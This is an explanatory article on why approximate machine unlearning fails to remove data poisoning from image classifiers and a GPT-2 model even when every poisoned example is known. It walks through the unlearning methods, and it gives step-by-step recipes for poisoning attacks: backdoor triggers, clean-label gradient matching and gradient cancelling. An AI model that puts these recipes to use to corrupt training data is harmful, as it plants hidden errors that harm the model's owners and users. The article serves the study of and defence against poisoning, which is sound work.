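# Why approximate machine unlearning fails to remove data poisoning even when every poisoned example is known

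## What is data poisoning, and why should known poison be easy to unlearn?

Approximate machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model with less computation than retraining, but it does not reliably remove data poisoning. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2025) tested eight such methods on image classifiers and a language model, and none consistently matched retraining without the poisoned examples. This seems odd, because the methods were given every poisoned example.

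### How training lets poison in

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each class, such as cat or truck. The network is trained on examples, each an input paired with a label. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small across the whole training set.

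The usual procedure is gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the loss on that batch fastest. Then it moves the parameters a short step the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ is the step size. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually runs for many epochs. Each example therefore contributes to many updates of the same parameters, and each update depends on the earlier ones. No part of the trained network comes from a single example alone, so an owner cannot delete an example from it the way one deletes a row from a table.

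In data poisoning, an attacker alters part of the training data, usually a small part, so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Such attacks are hard to carry out outside the laboratory because the attacker needs access to the data, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists several that happened. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, until it misclassified that family of ransomware. The attackers were able to poison these systems because they all kept learning from new input after their release.

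### Kinds of poisoning

Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's output whenever the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carried a particular sticker. With triggers such as a yellow Post-it note, accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%, so an owner who tested the model on ordinary signs would have seen almost nothing wrong.

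Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify particular inputs that the attacker picked in advance, and it needs no trigger. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a face-recognition system that misidentifies one person. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) needed only one poisoned picture to control how a network classified a chosen test image when the developer was adapting an existing network to a new task. They needed about 50 when the developer trained the whole network.

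Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers accuracy on all test data. In one early attack, a spam filter learned from spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail, then began to flag good messages as spam.

Any of these attacks can use "clean-label" poisons, which are examples whose inputs the attacker has subtly changed but whose labels are still correct. A person who checks the labels therefore finds no mistake. In malware detection, for example, an attacker can submit a doctored file to a shared database, where antivirus software outside the attacker's control labels it.

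### Where the hope came from

Removing polluted training data was among the earliest reasons given for machine unlearning. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang named privacy, usability and security as motives. The security motive concerned poisoned detectors, such as a spam filter that had come to block 60% of legitimate email. They argued that an owner who finds the polluted data must make the system forget it completely and quickly, because the system stays vulnerable until then.

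Retraining a detector of malicious JavaScript without one polluted sample took more than a day, while their method removed the sample's influence in under a second. This was possible because the detector's learning algorithm relies on counts, such as how many malicious programs contain a given feature. If the owner stores the counts, forgetting a sample means subtracting its contribution from them and recomputing a few probabilities. The resulting model is identical to the retrained one.

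Neural networks don't store such counts. For algorithms that learn by repeated steps, such as gradient descent, Cao and Yang proposed removing the bad samples and continuing training from the finished model. They reasoned that removing a few samples should make the model only slightly wrong, so a few more steps should correct it. For a detector of malicious PDF files, retraining from scratch took 42 steps on average, while continuing from the finished model took 2.4. Poison also seemed well suited to this method because there is usually little of it. In their attack on a social-network spam filter, poisoning 1.75% of the training data was enough.

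Unlike neural network training, the PDF detector's algorithm has a single solution and reaches it from any starting point. For algorithms that can reach different solutions, Cao and Yang could show that resuming training gives a complete result only if training could have started from the resumed state. They expected exceptions to be rare. But a network normally starts from random parameters, which will practically never match those of a trained and poisoned network, so their argument does not guarantee complete unlearning in deep learning.

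### What counts as success

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence the owner wants to remove, here the poisoned ones. The retain set is the rest of the training data. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and researchers judge unlearning against it.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the standard formally. Training involves chance, for example in the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so the same data can yield many different models. The comparison is therefore between two distributions of models. Write $\Theta'$ for the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ for the retrained model and $\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ for the distribution of outcomes. Unlearning is exact if

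$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

and approximate if

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \leq \tau$$

where $\mathrm{Dist}$ is some chosen measure of distance and $\tau$ is the gap one is willing to accept. The distance may compare the models' parameters or only their behaviour.

In practice, exact methods usually still retrain but, as Liu and colleagues explain, limit how much data the retraining involves. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing model's parameters, which takes much less computation. Many of the approximate methods used on neural networks are heuristics for which nobody has proved any value of $\tau$, so whether they come close to the retrained model has to be tested by experiment.

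Language model researchers also use "unlearning" for other aims, such as training a model to refuse certain questions. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for deleting a precisely specified set of data. Poison removal fits that strict sense well, and it is a demanding test because the model must lose a behaviour rather than a memorised text. If the poisoned examples caused the behaviour, a model retrained without them will lack it, so a properly unlearned model must lack it too.

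### Why full identification is the favourable case

Full identification means that the forget set contains every poisoned example, which few owners could count on. A real training set can hold millions of samples, and Cao et al., in *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning*, call it hopeless for an administrator to inspect them all by hand. They built a system, KARMA, to automate the search. What NIST calls poison forensics can also help, by tracing an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible.

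Suppose the search finds every poisoned example. Retraining on the retain set then removes the poison, because no step of the new training run uses a poisoned example. The retrained model may still get one of the attacker's chosen inputs wrong, as any classifier sometimes does, so an unlearning method should be compared with the retrained model's error rate rather than with zero. The owner's only remaining problem is that retraining takes a lot of compute. If an approximate method uses the same complete list and the backdoor still works, the failure comes from the unlearning method rather than from detection.

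Retraining can itself fail when only some of the poisoned examples are known. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) put a trigger into 500 training images, 1% of the total, and found that retraining brought no improvement when they had identified fewer than 80% of them. The poisoned images left in the retain set were enough to keep the backdoor working, so a method that imitated retraining perfectly would also have failed.

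### The four-step test

Pawelczyk and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025 and in a revised version in January 2026, built their experiments on full identification. The procedure has four steps:

1. Poison part of the training data.
2. Train a model on the corrupted data and measure the effect of the poison.
3. Run the unlearning method with the whole set of poisoned examples as the forget set.
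4. Measure the effect of the poison on the updated model.

The test depends on the measurement in step 2, because an attack that had no effect can't be used to test unlearning. Some attacks do fail, and the targeted attack on images worked for only about 30% of the test images the researchers aimed it at.

For backdoors and targeted poisoning, the researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. For indiscriminate poisoning, they measured test accuracy. They also used Gaussian poisons, which are training examples with recorded random noise added. These do the model no visible harm but leave a trace that the researchers can look for later. They checked test accuracy in every case, because a method can always remove a backdoor by ruining the model's accuracy. A method succeeds only if it brings both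 the poison's effect and the accuracy close to the retrained model's.

The image experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. In the basic set-up, the researchers poisoned 750 of them (1.5%), leaving a retain set of 49,250. They trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, for 100 epochs, so it trained on each poisoned picture 100 times. The unlearning method then got at most 10% of that computation, equivalent to 10 epochs. For the targeted attack, however, an appendix gives 40 epochs for the training run that checks whether the poison works. If the model to be repaired was also trained for only 40 epochs, the unlearning budget was a quarter of the original computation, which is more generous than the 10% figure suggests. The language experiments kept the 10% proportion, with ten epochs of further training on film reviews for GPT-2,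 a small language model, and one epoch for unlearning.

The test would mean little without a limit on compute. Retraining gives a perfect result, so a model's owner turns to approximate unlearning only to save compute, and a method that needs more compute than retraining is useless however well it works. Pawelczyk and colleagues set their limit at 10% of the compute used for retraining, following Google's unlearning challenge at NeurIPS 2023, and also tried 4%, 6% and 8%. They consider 10% generous. Researchers can afford to retrain a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as a standard of comparison, but even a tenth of the cost of training a large modern model is a serious expense.

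The ceiling also limits what a failure can prove. An experiment that stops at 10 epochs can show that a model is still poisoned after its owner has used a perfect list of the poisoned examples and a tenth of the compute needed to train it. It cannot rule out that the same method would remove the backdoor after 60 epochs.

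## How do approximate unlearning methods change a model?

An owner who wants to repair a poisoned network within that budget starts from the trained parameters and can use both the retain set and the forget set. Seven of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested run further training steps on one or both of these sets. The eighth, Selective Synaptic Dampening, shrinks selected parameters directly, without training. Below, $L_R(\theta)$ and $L_F(\theta)$ are the average losses on the retain set and the forget set for a network with parameters $\theta$.

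### Training on clean data alone

The simplest method is continued gradient descent (GD), which Cao and Yang proposed. The owner drops the poisoned examples and continues training from the poisoned parameters. Each step is the ordinary $-\eta\, g_t$, where $g_t$ is now the gradient of $L_R$ on a batch of clean examples. Cao and Yang reasoned that a few steps should be enough when the forget set is small. Researchers have proved this for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest value, and for some simple non-convex ones, but the loss of a deep network has no such shape. A second reason to hope that GD will work is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose what they learned from examples that no longer appear in training.

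Both arguments are weaker for poisoned data. An attacker designs poison so that a few examples have a large effect, which makes the distance to the retrained model hard to predict from the size of the forget set. Forgetting also requires updates that overwrite the old behaviour, but a backdoored network already classifies clean training pictures almost perfectly, so their loss and its gradient are close to zero. None of those pictures contains the trigger, so $L_R$ is about the same with or without the backdoor. GD could therefore leave the backdoor in place while accuracy stays high.

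Noisy gradient descent (NGD) adds a random vector to every step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_t + \xi_t), \qquad \xi_t \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise moves parameters even in directions where the clean gradient is zero, and is meant to blur any changes the poison made there. Training with differential privacy, which hides the contribution of any single example, uses a similar step. The noise level $\sigma$ is hard to choose because too little noise leaves the poison in place and too much damages everything else the network has learned. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried variances of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. At their step size of 0.001, even noise with the larger variance shifts each parameter by only about a millionth per step.

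A deep network passes its input through a series of layers, each with its own parameters. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) proposed two further methods, which save computation by freezing the early layers and changing only the last $k$. CFk (for "catastrophically forgetting") continues training those $k$ layers on the retain set. EUk (for "exact unlearning") resets them to fresh starting values and retrains them on the retain set, so "exact" applies only to those layers.

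Both methods are based on the assumption that early layers hold generic features, such as edges and textures, while later layers hold features specific to the dataset. Early layers also take the most computation to train, so skipping them saves a lot of it. But if the poison has altered the early layers, neither method can undo those changes. With $k = 3$, the value in the main study, most layers of a ResNet-18 stay exactly as the poisoned training left them.

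Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of some cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, trained a 110-layer network, and then applied their methods, CFk and EUk, with the mislabelled pictures as the forget set. Even after they retrained the last layer from scratch, the network still confused cats and dogs in pictures it had never trained on. The confusion shrank as they retrained more layers. They offered both methods as simple baselines and did not expect them to be gold-standard methods.

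EUk carries an additional risk to accuracy because it retrains the last layers from scratch. The original method repeats the whole training procedure for those layers, but the 10% limit allows at most ten epochs, which may not be enough to relearn the task.

### Training against the poisoned examples

Gradient ascent (GA) uses only the forget set and moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss there. In other words, it minimises

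$$-L_F(\theta)$$

The network learned the attacker's rule by gradient descent on the poisoned examples, so gradient ascent on the same examples should undo that learning. In an early version, the owner saved every parameter update during the original training and later subtracted those from batches that included forget-set examples. This is impractical when the poison is scattered across batches. With 750 poisoned pictures among 50,000 and batches of 128, about 86% of batches contain at least one. Over 100 epochs, the owner would have to store and then subtract some 33,000 updates, each as large as the network, which would remove most of the training. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, add that the result can be a poor substitute for the retrained model, particularly when the sequence of updates is long. The later version, which Pawelczyk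 and colleagues tested, computes new gradients from the finished model instead.

The main danger of gradient ascent is overshooting. The usual loss on an example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. Each tenfold cut in $p$ raises the loss by another 2.3, without limit, so gradient ascent has no natural place to stop. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed that in a simple linear classifier, the gradient an example contributes to its own class is proportional to $1 - p$. This factor rises from 0.01 when $p$ is 99% to 0.99 when $p$ is 1%, so the steps grow about a hundredfold as the unlearning succeeds, and they stay large after there is nothing left to unlearn. In language models, Zhang and colleagues saw general ability fall quickly to zero and the output turn to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

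Clean-label poisons pose a further difficulty for gradient ascent. In the targeted attack on images, the poisoned pictures all belong to one class and are correctly labeled, so raising the loss on them trains the network to misclassify ordinary-looking members of that class. Whether this also corrects the prediction for the attacker's chosen picture depends on how that picture and the poisons are linked inside the network. Ascent works more directly against a backdoor whose training labels are wrong, because it lowers the probability of the attacker's answer on pictures that contain the trigger.

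NegGrad+, which the main study's figures label NGP, adds clean data as a counterweight. It minimises

$$w\, L_R(\theta) - (1 - w)\, L_F(\theta)$$

where $w$ is a number between 0 and 1. Pawelczyk and colleagues set $w = 0.999$, so the retain loss counts 0.999/0.001 = 999 times as much as the forget loss. Both losses are averages, and the retain set is about 66 times larger, so a single clean picture counts only about 15 times as much as a single poisoned one.

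NegGrad+ descends on the clean-data loss with weight $w$ and ascends on the forget-set loss with weight $1-w$. Even at the main study's $w = 0.999$, the forget set can dominate the update, because a network that fits the clean data well has a very small gradient on it. This happens whenever the clean gradient is less than 1/999 the length of the forget gradient. The method can therefore fail if $w$ is too low, when it behaves like gradient ascent, or too high, when it hardly differs from continued gradient descent. Kurmanji and colleagues, who introduced NegGrad+, warn that training quickly explodes when $w$ is small. They used 0.95 for small experiments and 0.9999 for larger ones, including a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The main study's value gives the forget loss about ten times as much weight as 0.9999 does.

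SCRUB, from the same paper by Kurmanji and colleagues, replaces the labels in the forget term with the poisoned model's own answers. It keeps a frozen copy of the trained model, called the teacher, and adjusts a second copy, called the student. The student should agree with the teacher on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. To measure disagreement, SCRUB uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence

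$$\sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class $c$. It is zero when the two agree completely and has no upper limit. Write $D_R$ and $D_F$ for its average over the retain set and the forget set. SCRUB then minimises

$$\alpha\, D_R(\theta) + \gamma\, L_R(\theta) - D_F(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are adjustable weights. The middle term is the ordinary loss on clean examples, which protects accuracy. Kurmanji and colleagues found that the aims interfere and make the loss oscillate, so they alternate between an epoch on the forget set and an epoch on the retain set, and finish with extra epochs on the retain set to repair any damage.

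SCRUB worked well on a related problem. Kurmanji and colleagues mislabelled 100 pictures from two classes in a small training set, then counted how often the model confused those classes on test pictures. The damaged model made 92 such mistakes on average. Continued training on the clean data reduced this to 79, and SCRUB reduced it to 20, close to the retrained model's 18. However, randomly mislabelling pictures from two classes is a much cruder corruption than an optimised poison.

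Two features of the objective could cause problems with poisoned data. First, the teacher is the poisoned model, so the first term trains the student to copy it, including any damage that affects its outputs on clean inputs. Second, the last term only pushes the student's outputs on the forget set away from the teacher's, so the student has to learn the right outputs from the clean examples. The clean examples may also fail to limit how far the student diverges from the teacher, because $D_F$, like the loss in gradient ascent, can grow without bound.

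### Shrinking selected weights

Large networks memorise individual training examples, so Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, supposed that some parameters matter a great deal for the forget set and little for anything else. Their method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), finds those parameters and shrinks them towards zero.

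Its measure of importance comes from the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a model's output is to each parameter. For parameter $i$ and a dataset $S$, the importance $I_i(S)$ is the squared derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter, averaged over the examples in $S$. A high value means that a small change in the parameter would noticeably change the loss on those examples. SSD compares the importance for the forget set $F$ with the importance for the clean data $R$. If

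$$I_i(F) > a\, I_i(R)$$

it multiplies the parameter by

$$\min\!\left(\lambda\, \frac{I_i(R)}{I_i(F)},\ 1\right)$$

and otherwise leaves it alone. The threshold $a$ decides which parameters to shrink, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly.

With a threshold of 10 and a strength of 1, SSD selects a parameter with importance 50 for the forget set and 1 for the retain set, since 50 is more than 10. It multiplies the parameter by 1/50, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.01. The factor drops sharply at the threshold, from 1 (no change) at a forget importance of 9 to about 0.09 at 11.

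Foster and colleagues replace the retain set in these formulas with the whole training set so that they can compute its importance once and reuse it for every later request. They argue that the two sets' importances are nearly identical when the forget set is small, but how close they are depends on the parameter. With 1.5% of the data poisoned, the parameter in the example has an overall importance of 0.985 × 1 + 0.015 × 50 = 1.735. The factor rises from 0.02 to about 0.035, so including the poison in the calculation slightly protects the parameters it depends on most.

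SSD is fast and usually changes few parameters. When Foster and colleagues used it to remove the class "rocket" from a network trained on 100 classes, it altered 1.7% of the parameters. But SSD works only if the network uses different parameters for the poison and the clean data. If the attacker's rule depends on the same parameters as ordinary recognition, the ratio stays low and SSD leaves the rule in place. If the owner lowers the threshold to remove the rule, SSD also shrinks parameters that the network needs for clean inputs, and it has no training step to repair the damage.

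The parameters that SSD shrinks toward zero would not necessarily be zero in a retrained model. Goel and colleagues make a related point about every method that doesn't learn from the retain set. If mislabelled examples have left a model unable to tell two classes apart, a model retrained on the correct examples would learn the distinction, but a method that can only erase could not teach it. This limitation applies to both gradient ascent and SSD.

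### Settings in the main study

An unlearning method can fail because its idea is wrong or because its settings are poorly chosen. The table gives the settings that Pawelczyk and colleagues list for each method, where the learning rate is the step size $\eta$.

| Method | Data used | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| GD | Retain set | Learning rate 0.001, momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005; 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 epochs |
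| NGD | Retain set | As GD, with noise variance $10^{-7}$ or $10^{-6}$ |
| CFk | Retain set | Last 3 layers; learning rate 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001 |
| EUk | Retain set | Last 3 layers; learning rate 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001 |
| GA | Forget set | Similar to GD, but learning rate 0.000005 or 0.00001 |
| NegGrad+ | Both | Similar to GD and GA, with $w = 0.999$ |
| SCRUB | Both | $\alpha = 0.999$, $\beta = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
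| SSD | Both | "Diverse" values; a plot covers 0 to 0.10 |

For indiscriminate poisoning, they searched learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.00005 and reported each method's best accuracy. The top of that range is only a twentieth of the 0.001 listed for GD, which is itself cautious. Kurmanji and colleagues used 0.01 when they continued training on clean data for ten epochs. Smaller steps protect accuracy, but they also move the model less far from its poisoned state in the same number of epochs.

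The settings for SCRUB are hard to interpret because Pawelczyk and colleagues use a $\beta$ that isn't in the original paper's objective and don't state which term it multiplies. If it scales the term that pushes the student away from the teacher on the forget set, that term had a thousandth of its original weight.

SSD raises the most doubt. Foster and colleagues searched thresholds from 0.1 to 100 and strengths from 0.1 to 5, and chose a threshold of 10 and a strength of 1 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR data. Pawelczyk and colleagues plot results for a "selection weighting" between 0 and 0.10. If this is the threshold, every value in that range would give the same result at a strength of 1, because the formula's cap leaves a parameter unchanged unless it matters more to the forget set than to the comparison data. They also report that higher values dampened more parameters until accuracy fell,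 but raising the threshold in the published rule selects fewer parameters. They may have varied something else or scaled the threshold differently, but in either case the plot doesn't show what happens at a threshold near 10.

A wider search might have found better settings for several of these methods, but it would also have used compute that the owner is trying to save. Foster and colleagues ran SSD 50 times in their own search, which is practical for a method that takes about two minutes. But an owner who tried ten settings of a ten-epoch method would have used as much compute as retraining.

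### Methods in use since

Most of the eight methods remained in use after the main study first appeared in 2024. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) benchmarks 23 unlearning methods for image classifiers, two of them exact, and includes SCRUB and SSD. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) tests SCRUB and NegGrad+, and *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) tests SSD and a variant that rescales its importance ratio within each layer. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) includes CFk, EUk and SCRUB, and notes that the overwhelming majority of unlearning algorithms still rely on gradient ascent and fine-tuning.

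Among the newer methods for image classifiers, SalUn identifies the parameters that matter most for the forget set and fine-tunes only those, using random labels for the forget-set examples. Another method, ℓ1-sparsity, continues training on the retain set with a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters, which drives many of them to zero. *Potion* (2024) adapts SSD to unlearning poisoned data.

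For language models the main newcomer is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues designed to prevent the collapse caused by gradient ascent. They adapted it from preference training, in which a developer shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which is the text to forget. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to that text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

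$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. Unlike the objective of gradient ascent, this can never fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

$$\frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this factor starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 when the text's probability is a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth. Each example therefore has less effect on the updates as the model forgets it. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this weakening disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

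On a benchmark of invented author biographies, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results with NPO when forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. Researchers have since applied NPO to models that handle both images and text, as in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) still used it. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test it. NPO makes overshooting less likely, but like gradient ascent it only lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set, so it has the same difficulty with clean-label poisons, whose answers are correct.

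## Do image classifiers keep the poisoned behaviour?

After approximate unlearning, an image classifier mostly keeps a targeted error, but it can regain much of the accuracy it lost to indiscriminate poisoning. Pawelczyk and colleagues found this with ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. They used a different attack for each kind of poisoning, which partly explains the different results.

### Gradient matching

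The targeted attack is gradient matching, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Witches' Brew*. They describe a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker wants it to classify one particular bag as safe, and can make small changes to a few of the training pictures. The attacker can't add a picture of the bag with the wrong label, because a person looks over the training set.

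If the attacker could add that picture, ordinary training would do the rest, since each step would lower the loss of the label "safe" on it. Gradient matching produces nearly the same steps from other pictures. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to lower, which is the loss of the wrong label on the target picture. Let $g_P$ be the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the poisoned pictures, all of which have correct labels. A small training step $-\eta\, g_P$ changes the attacker's loss by about

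$$-\eta\; g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_P = -\eta\, \|g_{\text{adv}}\|\, \|g_P\| \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Whenever the cosine is positive, a step that fits the poisoned pictures better also moves the target picture towards the wrong label.

Ideally the two gradients would be equal at every point of training. That is infeasible because gradients vary enormously in length as training proceeds, so Geiping and colleagues match only their direction. They minimise

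$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_P(\Delta)}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\, \|g_P(\Delta)\|}$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes to the pixels. The value is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Take a network trained on clean data and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Choose some training pictures from the class that the attacker wants the target to fall into.
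3. Add small random changes to their pixels.
4. Adjust the changes to lower $\mathcal{B}$, cutting back any that exceed a set limit, and repeat this 250 times.
5. Start again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the set with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

The usual limit in the CIFAR-10 experiments was 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about 6% of the full range, which is small enough for the poisons to count as clean-label.

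The attacker matches the gradients at a single set of parameters, but the victim's network starts from different parameters and passes through many others during training. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attacker's loss falls at every step if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. They could not prove that the alignment lasts, so they measured it. The average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but only in an early phase of training on clean data.

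Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials on newly trained ResNet-18 networks when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. The feature-collision method of Shafahi and colleagues succeeded in 1.25% under the same conditions, because it suits fine-tuning an existing network rather than training one from scratch. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned. It did less well on a benchmark of 100 fixed CIFAR-10 cases that halved the usual limit on pixel changes, where it fooled between 45% and 55% of ResNet-18 networks.

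The poisoned pictures were also hard to find. Filters that look for unusual training examples did little better than random guessing, so an owner with a complete list of the poisons would be better placed than most.

### Results for targeted errors

Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned 750 pictures, with the same pixel limit of 16. Their version of the attack worked much less often than the original. They tried it on 100 random targets and it failed in 71.2% of cases, which left about 29 targets for testing unlearning.

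Data augmentation may explain the low rate. Developers usually shift, crop and mirror training pictures at random, which can disrupt carefully tuned pixel changes. When Geiping and colleagues ignored augmentation while making the poisons, their attack succeeded in 32.5% of trials against a victim that used it. Applying the same kinds of random changes while making the poisons raised the success rate to 91.25%. The pseudocode that Pawelczyk and colleagues give for the attack omits this step. If their code did too, and their victim networks trained on augmented pictures, a success rate of 29% is about what one would expect.

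The low success rate makes the sample small. If a method removed the error for half of 29 targets, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly a third to two thirds. That is enough to tell a method that works from one that does nothing, but not to rank methods with similar results. The targets may also lack variety, because one passage of the appendix gives "Truck" as the target class, although another describes a random choice.

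Keeping only the cases where the attack succeeded also slightly favours unlearning, so a method that leaves the error in place has failed a fairly lenient test. In some of these cases, the network may give the attacker's label by such a narrow margin that almost any change to its parameters could restore the correct prediction.

Pawelczyk and colleagues report that continued gradient descent, CFk and EUk typically preserved test accuracy but did little or nothing to remove the targeted error. NegGrad+ never came close to removing it. Gradient ascent was "somewhat effective" against the targeted poisons, but it always lowered test accuracy by well over ten percentage points.

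All the poisoned pictures belong to one class, which makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a network that completely forgot that class and nothing else would lose at most ten points. The fall was larger than that, so gradient ascent must also have damaged the recognition of other classes.

This damage also makes the attack success rate harder to interpret. The rate counts only cases in which the network gives the target the attacker's label, so it falls equally whether the target gets the correct label or a different wrong one. A network that has lost much of its accuracy will often give a different wrong label, which may account for some of gradient ascent's apparent success. In any case, an owner could hardly deploy such an inaccurate network.

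The retain set contains many correctly labelled pictures but not the target picture, so no clean example directly contradicts the wrong prediction. This helps explain why continued training fails. A real owner would also not notice the remaining error, because accuracy would be intact and they would not know which picture the attacker was targeting, even if they knew which pictures were poisoned. Pawelczyk and colleagues could measure the error because they had chosen the targets themselves.

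Noise strong enough to disrupt gradient matching also sharply reduces accuracy, at least when a developer adds it during the original training. When Geiping and colleagues tried differentially private training, getting the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures by more than 20 points.

### Gradient cancelling

For indiscriminate poisoning, Pawelczyk and colleagues used gradient cancelling, an attack that Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) developed in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. The attacker first chooses a bad set of parameters, $\theta_{\text{low}}$, and then makes poisons that cause training to settle there.

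To find $\theta_{\text{low}}$, the attacker takes a cleanly trained network and directly changes its parameters, keeping them within a limited distance of their original values, to make its accuracy as low as possible. Lu and colleagues used this method, called gradient-based parameter corruption, to reduce a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to about 73%.

The attacker has no access to the victim's parameters and can only influence them through the data. Gradient descent stops moving when the average gradient is zero. At $\theta_{\text{low}}$ the clean pictures have an average gradient $g_C$ that isn't zero, because the network fits them badly, and training on them alone would improve the network again. The poisons have to supply an equal and opposite gradient. If there are $\varepsilon$ poisons for every clean picture, and $g_P$ is now the average gradient of the poisons at $\theta_{\text{low}}$,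 the attacker minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \| g_C + \varepsilon\, g_P \|^2$$

The attacker copies ordinary training images, keeps their labels and adjusts their pixels by gradient descent. If the expression reaches zero, $\theta_{\text{low}}$ is a stationary point of training on the combined data.

Gradient matching depends only on the direction of the poisons' gradient, but gradient cancelling also depends on its length. With 750 poisons and 49,250 clean pictures, the average poison gradient would have to be about 66 times as long as the average clean gradient to cancel the clean pictures' total gradient.

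Lu and colleagues proved that this is sometimes impossible. Their clearest case is logistic regression, a simple two-class model. Let $t$ be the score that the model gives to an example's own label, positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong. The inner product of that example's gradient with the model's parameters is

$$-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}$$

which never falls below about $-0.28$, however extreme the example. If the same inner product for the clean data averages $c > 0$, the poisons can cancel it only if $\varepsilon \geq c/0.28$. With $c = 0.14$, for instance, the attacker needs at least half as many poisons as there are clean examples. Below that threshold, no poisoned dataset of any design can make the chosen parameters a resting point.

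For neural networks, Lu and colleagues derived a similar condition that is necessary but may not be sufficient. The threshold they considered most informative was 1.29 poisons per clean picture for their ResNet-18. Their more conservative threshold is roughly a quarter of that, still far above the 1.5% to 2.5% of poison that Pawelczyk and colleagues used. With so little poison, the attack probably cancels only part of the clean gradient, and training settles at a model that is damaged but better than $\theta_{\text{low}}$.

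Partial cancellation can still do a lot of harm. In Lu and colleagues' tests, adding 3% poison lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points. Two other attacks, one of them an adaptation of gradient matching, lowered it by about 6 points.

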